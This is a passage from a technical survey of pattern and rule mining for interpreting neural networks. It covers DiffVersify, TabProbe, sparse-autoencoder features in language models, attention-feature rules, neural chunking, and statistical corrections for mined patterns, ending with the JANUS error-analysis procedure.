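In *DiffVersify* (2024), Chataing, Perez and colleagues tried to fix two weaknesses of DiffNaps: several hidden units can learn nearly the same pattern, and some rows may match no pattern. DiffVersify penalises similarity between the weights of different hidden units. After training, it uses non-negative matrix factorisation to find patterns that often occur in the same rows and merge them into longer ones.

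Chataing and colleagues reran DiffNaps for comparison. The table shows their results, averaged over five runs, beside the scores Walter and colleagues originally reported.

| Dataset | DiffNaps AUC: original / rerun | DiffVersify AUC | Patterns: DiffNaps rerun / DiffVersify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.56 / 0.34 | 0.55 | 10 / 22 |
| Disease diagnosis | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.90 | 3,694 / 3,241 |
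| Breast cancer or healthy tissue | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.95 | 183 / 2,875 |
| Breast cancer subtypes | 0.86 / 0.79 | 0.93 | 939 / 11,630 |

DiffVersify beat the rerun on all four datasets, but its large advantage on heart disease disappears if the original score is used instead. The breast cancer figures may not be comparable across the two papers, because Walter and colleagues list about 20,000 features and Chataing and colleagues only 1,976.

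DiffVersify scored higher, but it also partly brought back pattern explosion. It found 11,630 patterns in the subtype data, which has only 187 samples, or 62 patterns per sample. On the data with cancerous and healthy tissue, the average share of a pattern's rows in its main class was 0.61, compared with 0.84 for DiffNaps and a minimum possible value of 0.5 with two classes. Chataing and colleagues suggest adding patterns in order of coverage until every row has at least one, and about a hundred were enough for this dataset.

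On data with planted patterns, DiffVersify did better than DiffNaps when there was more noise or more classes. DiffNaps did better when the number of features varied, with an average F1 of 0.89 against 0.81 for DiffVersify. BinaPs returned no patterns on either breast cancer dataset, although it had handled genome data with far more features. An analyst who saw only that result might wrongly conclude that the data had no structure.

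### Rules and numerical ranges

*Differentiably Discovering Sets of Rules* (2026) extends the approach from sets of units to association rules, which also show which units predict which others. It uses an autoencoder called RuleNaps. One part of the hidden layer finds groups of associated features, and another splits each group into the left and right sides of a rule. RuleNaps finds the same kind of rule that ExplaiNN mines between layers, and it scales to hundreds of thousands of features.

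All of these miners need a table of ones and zeros, which discards the sizes of the activations. Diop and Plantevit (2026), in *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data*, avoid this with DiffInt, whose hidden units each learn a range of values for every feature. If a unit's range for a feature is from *l* to *u*, a value *x* belongs to it to the degree

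$$I(x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{x-l}{\tau}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{u-x}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The constant τ sets how gradually the score changes at the edges of the range. With τ = 0.1 and a range from 0.2 to 0.6, a value of 0.4 scores 0.78 and a value of 0.9 scores 0.05. Because the score changes smoothly, gradient descent can adjust the edges.

DiffInt learns from normal cases and flags a new case as an anomaly if it reconstructs the case badly. Across 48 datasets, it had the best average rank among 23 methods, although six others were statistically tied with it. Diop and Plantevit stress that DiffInt doesn't look for a minimal set of patterns. The ranges it learns are readable, but an ordinary neural network turns them back into feature values, so that half of the model remains opaque.

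For prediction, *Neural Rule Lists* (Xu, Walter and Vreeken, 2025) learns the cut-offs for numerical features together with an ordered list of if-then rules.

### Rules from questions to a pretrained model

*Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules* (Karabulut, Daza and colleagues, 2026) presents TabProbe, a method that gets rules by querying a tabular foundation model instead of counting rows. Such a model has already learned from many tables and can predict a missing column in a new table without further training.

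1. Choose one or two items for the left side of a rule, such as "antiviral = yes" and "malaise = yes", and give every other feature equal probabilities for its values.
2. For each feature in turn, hide it and ask the model to predict it from the rest, with the original table as context.
3. Accept the left side if the model gives each of its items a probability above one threshold, such as 0.5.
4. Make a rule to any other item whose probability is above a second threshold, such as 0.8.

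Aerial+, an earlier method by some of the same researchers (*Neurosymbolic Association Rule Mining*, 2025), similarly probes an autoencoder trained on the table itself. It performs worse on small tables because the autoencoder has too little data to learn from.

On five medical tables with about 100 rows each, TabProbe returned an average of 286 to 378 rules, depending on the foundation model. FP-Growth, a standard frequent-itemset miner, returned 1,462 with a minimum support of 0.1. A classifier built from the rules was 84.5% accurate with the best foundation model and 83.5% accurate with FP-Growth. On five larger tables, FP-Growth was more accurate by about 1.5 percentage points but needed more rules.

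TabProbe reduces the number of rules, but it was the slowest method tested, and Karabulut and colleagues recommend it only for small and medium tables. With 4,096 units, testing every pair on the left side would take about 34 billion rounds of prediction. Step 3 is also a poor fit for sparse activations, because a unit active on 5% of inputs would rarely reach a probability of 0.5 unless the other unit on the left side strongly predicted it.

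Karabulut and colleagues suggest that such rules could help interpret neural networks, since the rules come from a model's own predictions. But they judged the rules by their fit to the data. To show that the rules explain the foundation model, they would have to test how well the rules predict its answers to new questions.

### Readable by design, or an explanation of another model?

The hidden layer of BinaPs or DiffNaps is a new latent space designed to be readable. Its patterns describe the training table, so they explain another model only if the table records that model's behaviour.

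An analyst could give DiffNaps a network's activation matrix as the table and the network's predictions as the labels. DiffNaps would look for groups of units associated with each prediction. Nobody appears to have published such a run with BinaPs or DiffNaps. The speed tests suggest that thousands of units would be manageable, but activations may lack the compact groups that researchers plant in artificial tables. The patterns also couldn't require a unit to be off unless the analyst added a second column for each unit.

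The closest published work seems to be *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trains an autoencoder with on/off hidden units on the internal vectors of language models. But the autoencoder's weights are real numbers, and a hidden unit switches on when a weighted sum of all the model's units reaches zero, so nobody can read it as a short list of units. To find out what a hidden unit responds to, Cho and colleagues ask a language model to describe the text that activates it.

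Iacus and Qi (2026), in *ISBC*, instead compress a text model's vectors into a few on/off units, 16 in their main tests. Sixteen units have only 65,535 itemsets, so an analyst could check them all. Each itemset selects a group of documents, which a person can read to see what they share. But the text model doesn't compute with these 16 units, and the compression discards some of the information in its vectors. Across 127,600 news items, the units formed 12,174 different complete on/off combinations, and 4,445 of these occurred only once. Iacus and Qi caution that the complete combinations depend partly on the random starting point of training, so they don't treat them as a unique set of categories.

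## Does the approach work on language models?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Each layer represents every token as a latent vector, so an analyst can build an activation matrix with one row per token and run any of the miners described so far. The choice of columns mostly determines whether the resulting patterns are meaningful.

### What a threshold on neurons can hide

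Neurons are the obvious columns, but many are polysemantic. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an attempt to describe the neurons of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, one at a time. The descriptions matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons with a correlation of at least 0.8, but failed for the vast majority.

Combining neurons can help, as in the earlier wild boar example, but a concept may also lie along a direction in the latent space. It is then represented by a weighted sum of many units and need not correspond to any set of on/off units. In the earlier two-unit layer, for example, concept A has the vector (1, 1) and concept B has (1, −1), and we assume that the vectors add when both concepts occur.

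| Concepts in the text | Vector | On/off row | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | (1, −1) | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | (2, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows are identical after thresholding, so no itemset of these units can separate texts with both concepts from texts with B alone. The last two columns separate all four cases, so using them as items would reveal patterns that no search over the original units could find.

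### Sparse autoencoders as a source of items

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such sums from data. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what SAEs are good for, give a common version:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here *x* is the model's latent vector. The encoder computes one weighted sum for each feature in the dictionary, and TopK sets all but the *K* largest sums to zero. The decoder rebuilds *x* from the few that remain, and training reduces the squared error between *x* and its reconstruction. The dictionary is usually much larger than the latent vector, because a large body of text contains many concepts, though each token involves only a few. In the example above, an SAE with two features could learn exactly the last two columns.

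SAE features suit pattern mining for two reasons. Their meanings, such as "Arabic text" or "citations in scientific papers", are often clearer than those of neurons. They also give short rows, since most entries are zero.

But many features have no obvious name. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights of two Gemma-2 models to find the ten tokens that each feature promotes most. They counted a feature as semantic if those tokens were alike in spelling and meaning, as with "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust", and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features passed, though the exact share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng set partly by inspection. A feature that fails may still do something useful, such as steering attention in the next layer. A pattern made of features without obvious names would need a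 redescription, just like a pattern of neurons.

The SAE is also a second model to train, and its features may not be those the language model uses. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares SAE features with ordinary neurons from feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The table shows some of the results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy measures how well a few items can predict properties of the text, such as its sentiment. Absorption measures how far a simple concept is split among several items, so lower is better.

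| Items | Variance reproduced | Probing accuracy | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.087 |
| All neurons | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.000 |
| Only the ten most active neurons per token | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.000 |
| All neurons of an untrained model | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.007 |

The SAE's lead over the neurons in probing is small, which fits the earlier finding that neurons in this type of layer describe a model's features about as sparsely as SAEs do. An untrained model with random weights also comes close, so the probing score partly reflects information that any network passes on from its input. The third row of the table matters most for pattern mining. Keeping only the ten most active neurons would give an analyst short rows to mine, but those neurons reproduce only 16% of the variation in the layer's output, compared with 70% for the SAE.

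### Rules for attention features

Features become more useful if an analyst knows what turns them on. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extract rules for this from a model's attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. At position *t*, a head computes a weighted average over the tokens so far:

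$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, W_V x_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{s_{t,j}}}, \qquad s_{t,i} = x_t^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K x_i.$$

The weight *a*<sub>*t*,*i*</sub> is the attention that token *i* receives. The weights sum to 1, so more attention for one token means less for the others.

Friedman and colleagues use one SAE for the vectors that enter the head and another for the head's output. Each of their rules links two input features to an output feature *u*. One input feature, the key *k*, is active on an earlier token, and the other, the query *q*, is active on the current token. Two scores describe the link:

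$$\text{value}(k) = d_k^{\top} W_V^{\top} u, \qquad \text{attention}(q,k) = d_q^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K d_k,$$

where *d* is the direction of an input feature. The value score measures how much *k* raises *u* when the head attends to it. The attention score measures how strongly *q* makes the head attend to *k*.

If both scores are high, the result is a skip-gram rule such as "Vancouver … speaks → English", where the dots stand for any words in between. Suppose, at the word "speaks", "Vancouver" has *s* = 2 and a value of 1, while five other words have 0 for both. "Vancouver" then gets *e*² / (*e*² + 5) = 60% of the attention, and the output feature for "English" has an activation of 0.60.

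An absence rule arises when another key takes attention away. If the text also contains "Montreal", with *s* = 3 and a value of −0.1, the activation falls to 0.17. Most of this drop comes from the lost attention, since the activation would fall to 0.23 even if the value were 0. Friedman and colleagues found a real case in a feature that is active at the end of web addresses, with the rule "*://* … *com*". The word "twitter" suppresses this feature, mainly by taking attention away, since its value score is only just below zero (−0.007, against 0.119 for "://").

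Counting rules depend on how often a word occurs. If the words for and against an output feature receive equal attention and have values of 1 and −1 respectively, the feature is active only when the words for it outnumber those against it. One feature in GPT-2's first layer tended to be more active when "games" appeared several times. An ordinary itemset can't represent how often a word occurs, because its items are only present or absent.

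### Choosing among 604 million pairs

The input SAE has 24,576 features, so there are about 604 million key-query pairs for each output feature. Friedman and colleagues narrow these down without counting any rows of data.

1. Take the 100 key features with the highest value scores.
2. For each, take the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. This leaves 10,000 pairs.
3. Rank the pairs by the product of the two scores. Alternatively, use a small set of texts to measure how much a slight change in each pair's attention score would change the output feature, and rank them by that.
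4. Keep the top pairs. The description predicts that the output feature is active if any of them matches.

The shortlist can miss features that matter, much as CIE can. Suppose a feature is active whenever the previous token is an adjective. The previous token's position determines the attention and its meaning determines the value, so no single key feature needs a high score on both. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this and assume for simplicity that the same features matter for attention and value.

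### How well the rules predict activation

Friedman and colleagues tested 100 output features from every attention head in GPT-2 small. For each feature, they collected the text prefixes that activated it most and an equal number of random prefixes that did not activate it. Precision is the share of predicted activations that were real, which is the same as a rule's confidence. Recall is the share of real activations that the rules predicted.

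Friedman and colleagues plot both measures as curves and describe the fit as relatively good. They conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. Ranking pairs by their effect on the output gave higher recall with fewer rules than ranking by weights alone, but lower precision. Some features need far fewer than 100 rules. The single pair "If … then" accounted for most of the behaviour of one first-layer feature, while a feature for cars needed a longer list that included "vehicle … cruise" and "truck … seat".

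As with INSIDE-GNN's descriptions, a balanced test makes the rules look more precise than they would be on ordinary text, where a feature is inactive on most tokens. Random inactive prefixes are also easy to reject, because few of them resemble the active ones. The measure counts precision as 1 when the rules predict no activations.

Skip-gram rules fit less well in the later layers, where scores were lower even with more rules per feature. Some of these features may depend on three or more tokens in sequence. Input features also map easily to particular tokens in the first layer, but in later layers they are products of earlier attention and feed-forward layers, and the rules leave out the feed-forward part.

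Absence rules are common, although the paper gives three figures for the share of features that have one: over a quarter, over a third and a majority. To find them, Friedman and colleagues took only each feature's strongest pair and looked for a distractor, another key with a higher attention score and a negative value score. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that contained a skip-gram pattern also contained a distractor. They tested the effect directly in the first layer by adding one to four copies of the distractor to the start of texts that activated the feature. The activation fell further with each copy.

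This result shows a weakness in the usual way of describing features, which is to read the texts that activate them most. Those texts would rarely contain "twitter", so a reader would conclude that the feature responds to web addresses in general. A miner given only those texts would make the same mistake. To avoid it, the miner would also need texts that don't activate the feature, and columns that record which words are absent.

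GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. The rules also predict only whether a feature of one attention head is active, not the model's next output.

### CircuitLens: what the activating texts have in common

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) addresses features that respond to several different things. It uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate a feed-forward layer rather than copy a latent vector. Its method, CircuitLens, groups the texts that activate a feature by what caused the activation.

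1. Sample 100 texts that activate the feature, from weak activations to strong ones.
2. For each text, list the main contributors to the activation. A contributor is either an earlier transcoder feature or an attention head combined with a relative position, such as "two tokens back".
3. Discard contributors that appear in less than a set share of the texts.
4. Measure the similarity of each pair of texts by dividing the number of contributors they share by the number that either of them has. Texts with contributors {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*a*, *b*, *d*} have a similarity of 2/4 = 0.5.
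5. Cluster the texts by similarity, and have a language model describe each cluster from only the tokens that contributed. The language model then merges these descriptions into one.

Step 3 applies a minimum support threshold. The lists of contributors form a table that an itemset miner could use directly. Clustering gives a weaker guarantee than mining because DBSCAN, the clustering algorithm, links texts through chains of close neighbours, so two texts in one cluster may have no contributor in common.

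In Gemma-2-2B, the method produced an average of 1.05 clusters per feature in the first layer, 4.5 in layer 7 and about 3 in layers 12 and 21. One feature in layer 12 was puzzling because it activated on many kinds of words. The contributing tokens showed that it responded to things the text had already mentioned or marked as known, with words such as "the", "this" or "former". A feature in layer 21 activated on words such as "on", but its main effect was to produce phrases like "the basis of" and "based on".

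Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested the descriptions using a language model as judge, which measured, for instance, whether new texts written to fit a description activated the feature. CircuitLens scored best when it used 2.3 billion tokens of text. With only 24 million tokens, its descriptions were still competitive with, and sometimes better than, those that other methods based on activations in the larger collection. The gain can't be credited to the clusters alone, because CircuitLens also hides irrelevant tokens from the model that writes the descriptions.

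All methods did badly on faithfulness, which measures whether changing a feature shifts the model's output in the direction the feature's description implies. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suspect that other features compensate for the change, and suggest intervening on groups of features instead.

A free-text description can be vague even when the cluster it describes is clear. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) restricts the describing model to a structured pattern language and to the fewest components that describe the activating text precisely, so the resulting descriptions are closer to mined patterns than to free-text captions.

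### Chunks of population activity

Another approach keeps the original neurons but drops the on/off threshold. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, define a chunk as a set of neurons *C* together with their typical activations. A latent vector *h* belongs to the chunk if

$$\frac{\lVert h_C - \bar{h}_C \rVert^2}{d} \le \Delta,$$

where *h̄*<sub>*C*</sub> is the average activity of those neurons, *d* is the size of the whole vector and Δ is the allowed deviation. A chunk therefore requires its neurons to be near particular values, not just on.

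For small networks, Wu and colleagues replace each neuron's activation with the number of its nearest cluster, so the network's state at each moment becomes a string of digits. They then mine frequent patterns over time by repeatedly merging the strings that most often follow each other, as some text compressors do. In networks that learned sequences containing the pattern ABCD, the recurring strings matched the recurring letters, and a lookup table recovered the input perfectly on unseen data.

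Counting strings is impractical for LLaMA-3-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 units, so the analyst must first name a concept, such as the word "cheese". The method averages the activity at every occurrence of the word and keeps the units that always stay within a set distance of their average. It tries 40 distances and uses the one that best detects the word in training text. Chunks for "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" detected their words in test sentences with few false alarms in every layer, and did so better than the most relevant individual SAE features. Wu and colleagues also detected the 100 most common English words in language models with other architectures.

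The comparison with SAEs gives the chunks an advantage, because each chunk can use many neurons selected for the word being tested. The SAE learned its features without information about the test words, and each feature had to detect a word by itself.

Wu and colleagues then changed the activity inside LLaMA-3. Setting the "cheese" neurons to their average values made the model more likely to write about cheese. Setting them to zero could make it avoid the word, even when the prompt invited it. The first result is more informative, because zeroing the neurons might disrupt the model in ways unrelated to cheese. The method selects neurons that are steady whenever the word occurs, and these can include neurons that are equally steady on all other text. Zeroing the neurons selected for an unrelated word would show how much of the effect is specific to "cheese".

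When the analyst has no concept in mind, a third method learns a dictionary of 2,000 typical vectors for each layer and matches every token to the closest one. Wu and colleagues trained it on Jane Austen's *Emma*. An earlier version of the work, *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), reports that some dictionary entries corresponded closely to a single part of speech, such as possessive nouns. This method is clustering rather than pattern mining, because it compares whole vectors and gives each token only one entry, so it can't describe a token as a combination of several patterns.

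### Known concepts and unknown ones

Whether SAE features are worth mining depends partly on how useful they are, which researchers still dispute. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 datasets with questions such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. One set of probes used up to 128 SAE features of Gemma-2-9B, while five standard methods used the model's latent vectors directly.

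For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on test data. Adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered test performance on average, although they came first on 14 of the 113 datasets. SAE probes didn't help when there were few training examples, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. They often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data, for example by being in another language.

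Peng and colleagues argue that such results don't count against using SAEs for discovery. A probe looks for a concept the analyst has already named, and the SAE's imperfect reconstruction loses some information about it. In discovery, the analyst doesn't know which concept to look for, and an SAE supplies a list of candidates. They cite a study that used SAE features to form hypotheses about what makes people click on news headlines. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, and raters found them more helpful. In another study, researchers found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before a model began the line of verse ending in that word, which suggested the model had planned the rhyme. An unreliable feature does less harm in discovery, because researchers can label the data for the suggested concept and test it directly.

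The distinction favours pattern mining, whose purpose is to find combinations that nobody specified, but it doesn't settle the matter. Movva co-led the position paper and led the headline study, so the two aren't independent. Kantamneni and colleagues also did try some tasks that look like discovery, such as finding misleading correlations and labelling errors in datasets. SAEs seemed promising on these tasks at first, but simpler methods then achieved similar results.

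The probing tests also provide little evidence about combinations of features. Kantamneni and colleagues chose features one at a time, by how much their average activation differed between the two classes. This method would have excluded two features that are informative only together, as in the exclusive-or problem, before training began.

### Mining features that are active together

Most discovery work still examines features one at a time. *HalluSAE* (2026), for example, links some features to errors where a language model gives a wrong number and others to errors where it names the wrong person or thing. No study seems to have run an itemset or association-rule miner on the SAE features of a language model.

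The closest work on language models is *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026), which analyses a textbook. The method first keeps only the features relevant to the book's subject. It treats a feature as present in a sentence if its strongest activation on any token exceeds a threshold set for that feature. It then uses the resulting table of ones and zeros to count how often features occur together in sentences, paragraphs and chapters, and draws the strongest links as a graph. The graph records only pairs, so it can't show whether three linked features ever occur all together.

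Mining larger sets should be feasible, because a miner only has to count combinations that occur. In the transcoders that Golimblevskaia and colleagues used, about 6 features are active on a token in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which makes 15 pairs and 20 triples. In the first eight layers, 70 to 88 are active. A token with 80 active features contains 3,160 pairs and 82,160 triples, still far fewer than all the possible triples in a dictionary of thousands of features. If each row is a token, however, features active on "Vancouver" and "speaks" never share a row. Using one row per sentence puts them together, but it makes the rows much longer and loses the word order.

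SAE features also have a flaw called absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. A feature for web addresses might be inactive on Twitter addresses because another feature covers them, and an itemset that requires the general feature would then miss those rows. Requiring at least one of several features, rather than all of them, avoids this. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) uses such a condition to look for the smallest groups of features that identify nouns, verbs and other categories. On unseen text, some groups were also active on other categories, and groups matched categories one to one only to a limited extent.

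Another risk is that features change when concepts combine. If one set of features is active for concept A and another for concept B, a miner would predict that both sets are active when A and B occur together. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tested this on artificial data. With 100 underlying concepts, the active features were close to the two sets combined, but with only 10, some of the expected features were no longer active.

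*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that features may reliably be active together either because they jointly represent one concept, such as a position on a scale, or because two separate concepts often occur in the same texts. Filtering by lift or WRAcc would remove pairs that involve features active on nearly every input, but neither measure can distinguish these two cases.

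Interventions can at least show whether a combination of features affects the model's output. In the last layer of an image classifier, the effects of removing several units add up, but inside a language model, later layers can make the joint effect larger or smaller than the sum. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) found that the effects of individual SAE features were often not enough to predict the effect of a group, and that adding a term for each pair improved the prediction. For example, if removing either of two features lowers the score of the next word by 1 but removing both lowers it by 3, the single-feature effects miss the extra drop of 1. A pattern miner could propose candidate pairs, and interventions could test which of them have such a joint effect.

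## Could a mined pattern be an accident of chance or settings?

A miner that searches a million itemsets will find some that match the model's predictions by chance. A layer of 20 units has 1,048,575 non-empty itemsets. If none of them has a real association with the predicted label and an analyst tests each one at the usual 5% level, about 52,000 could still pass, because such a test accepts an unrelated itemset up to 5% of the time.

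The test computes a p-value, the probability of an association at least as strong as the observed one if the pattern and the label were unrelated. In the earlier ten-row table, {*a*, *c*} occurs in three rows, all with positive predictions. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten rows, and 10 of them include only positive rows, so the p-value is 10/120 = 0.083. This pattern had the maximum lift of 2, but it would fail the test even if the analyst had tried no other pattern.

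### Correcting for the number of tests

The familywise error rate is the chance of accepting at least one false pattern. With 100 independent tests at the 5% level, it is over 99%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps this rate at 5% or below no matter how the patterns overlap.

This correction misses some real patterns. For 20 units, the threshold falls to about 0.00000005. In a large table where half the predictions are positive, an itemset that occurs in *x* rows, all positive, has a p-value of about 2<sup>−*x*</sup>, so it must occur in at least 25 rows to pass.

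The correction can be less strict. Hämäläinen and Webb (2017) explain in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* that an itemset too rare to reach the significance threshold can't cause a false positive, so the analyst need not count it as a test. If only 50,000 itemsets occur in at least 20 rows, the analyst can divide the significance level by 50,000, and itemsets in 20 rows can pass. The required significance then determines the minimum support, which analysts otherwise choose by habit.

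Bonferroni is also too strict when patterns overlap, because {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*} share many rows and tend to pass or fail together. Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues (2015), in *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing*, allow for this with a permutation test:

1. Shuffle the labels among the rows. This breaks any link between patterns and labels but leaves the overlaps between patterns unchanged.
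2. Find the smallest p-value of any pattern in the shuffled table.
3. Repeat this 1,000 to 10,000 times.
4. Set the threshold so that at most 5% of the shuffled tables contain a pattern that passes.

Resampling also limits the familywise error rate to 5%, provided that the p-values of the false patterns behave the same whether or not other patterns are real. It finds more real patterns than Bonferroni but takes much more computation. Llinares López and colleagues made the test up to a thousand times faster on real data by mining the table once for all the shuffles. *Alice and the Caterpillar* (2025) favours resampling because Bonferroni misses too many real patterns. *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery* (2009) shows that standard corrections can be applied to the output of any mining algorithm when the p-values are computed from randomised data.

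The choice of what to shuffle defines what counts as chance. Shuffling labels can test a rule that links units to a prediction, but not whether two units are active together more often than by chance. To test that, Hämäläinen and Webb describe swap randomisation, which rearranges the 1s in a binary table while keeping every row and column total. If rows are inputs and columns are units, keeping the row totals matters because a few inputs that activate nearly every unit could otherwise make unrelated units look linked.

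Shuffling also assumes that the rows are interchangeable, which is often false for activation matrices. INSIDE-GNN's table for Mutagen had about 131,000 rows, one per atom, but the atoms came from only 4,337 molecules, and all atoms in a molecule share its predicted label. Shuffling labels atom by atom would treat the atoms as 131,000 separate cases, and chance patterns could look highly significant. An analyst should instead shuffle labels between whole molecules or, for a language model, between whole texts.

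### Accepting some errors, or using new data

An analyst who will check the patterns later may tolerate a few false ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of accepted patterns that are false. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{m},$$

where *q* is the chosen limit. It then accepts the first *k* patterns. Suppose ten patterns have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018 and six values above 0.2. With *q* = 0.05, the procedure accepts four, while Bonferroni accepts only the first.

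The limit is an average over many analyses, so a single list may contain a larger share of false patterns. It also holds only if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. A variant without this condition divides the thresholds by about ln *m* + 0.58, where *m* is the number of itemsets tested. For a million itemsets, the divisor is about 14.

Holding out data reduces the number of tests. The analyst searches one part of the data, picks perhaps 20 patterns by any method, and tests only those on the rest. The Bonferroni correction then divides the significance threshold by 20, however many itemsets were searched, and still limits the chance of any false positive to the chosen level. However, both steps have fewer rows to work with, and the result depends on the split, since a rare pattern may occur in only one part.

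Holdout data are often easy to get when the aim is to explain a model's predictions, because the analyst can run the model on new inputs without needing true labels. Error patterns do need true labels, so holdout data for them are harder to get.

### Why a short list is not a guarantee

Significance tests don't remove redundant patterns. In Hämäläinen and Webb's example, being male is associated with prostate cancer. Adding the item "has a name containing G" gives no new information, but the three-item pattern is still more common than it would be if being male were independent of the other two items. A mining algorithm can add many such irrelevant items to one real pattern.

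MDL selection, which PREMISE and ExplaiNN use, usually leaves out redundant patterns. It also gives some protection against chance, because a pattern must save more bits in describing the data than it takes to state. PREMISE needs about 20 bits to name a pair of words from a vocabulary of 1,000, and a weak association can't save that many.

But the score doesn't let the analyst set a limit on the chance of a false pattern. PREMISE's additional significance test doesn't correct for the number of candidates it tries. Hedderich and colleagues acknowledge that there is no suitable correction and rely on the MDL score to reject the remaining false patterns. An analyst can estimate how well this works by shuffling the labels, rerunning the miner and counting the patterns it returns.

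### JANUS: a threshold set by decoys

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents JANUS, a procedure that checks proposed explanations of a language model's errors and uses shuffled patterns to set the reporting threshold.

1. Fix a list of *L* yes/no properties of the test questions, such as "the question is long", before looking at the errors.
2. Divide the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set.
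3. For each property, compute the difference in error rate between discovery questions with and without it.
4. Make *K* decoys by picking properties at random and shuffling their yes/no values among the questions. Compute the same difference for each decoy.
5. For a possible threshold τ, count the properties *R*(τ) and decoys *D*(τ) whose difference is at least τ in either direction. Choose the smallest τ for which

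$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1, R(\tau))} \le 0.10.$$

6. Report a property if it reaches τ and if its difference on the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

The ratio in step 5 estimates the share of selected properties that are false. With 10 properties and 200 decoys, each decoy counts as 0.05 of a property. If 6 properties and 8 decoys reach the threshold, the estimate is 0.4 / 6, or about 7%.

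Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on 160 questions that asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to find a code in a set of linked tables. The model answered 102 correctly. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties.

| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Long chain of lookups | 65.0% | 7.5% |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% |
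| Long chain, indirect question, confusing rows | 70.0% | 31.4% |
| Long chain, confusing rows | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Long chain, flattened tables | 57.5% | 29.2% |
| Needed rows near the ends of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% |

Repantis and colleagues treat the first five as one finding, since all involve long chains. The fifth is misleading if read as a combined effect of long chains and flattened tables. Among the 80 long-chain questions, the model got 57.5% wrong in the half with flattened tables and 72.5% wrong in the other half, so flattening was associated with fewer errors. JANUS confirmed the combination only because it compared questions that had both features with all other questions, most of which had short chains.

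JANUS confirmed no patterns on samples from two public benchmarks. SliceLine, an earlier search tool, found a group of LongBench v2 questions with a 93% error rate, but its search doesn't show how often a rate that high would arise by chance. In a separate analysis of the same benchmark, the error rate was 36 percentage points lower for questions whose texts mentioned many names. The p-value was 0.008, but the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the 34 properties tested raised it to 0.28. On the holdout questions, the difference shrank to 5 points.

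### JANUS's false alarms and missed patterns

Repantis and colleagues measured false reports by shuffling the errors 50,000 times, so that any pattern reported was false. For comparison, they used Benjamini–Hochberg with *q* = 0.10 and the same holdout check. They also planted one real pattern in simulated data and counted how often JANUS confirmed it.

| Test set | Properties / decoys | Any false report: Benjamini–Hochberg | Any false report: JANUS | Real difference of 5 / 10 / 15 points confirmed |
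|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 10 / 200 | 1.4% | 3.3% | 0.9% / 3.3% / 8.7% |
| MuSiQue | 7 / 100 | 1.6% | 2.6% | 1.0% / 3.7% / 9.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 / 100 | 1.4% | 8.5% | 0.4% / 1.5% / 3.8% |

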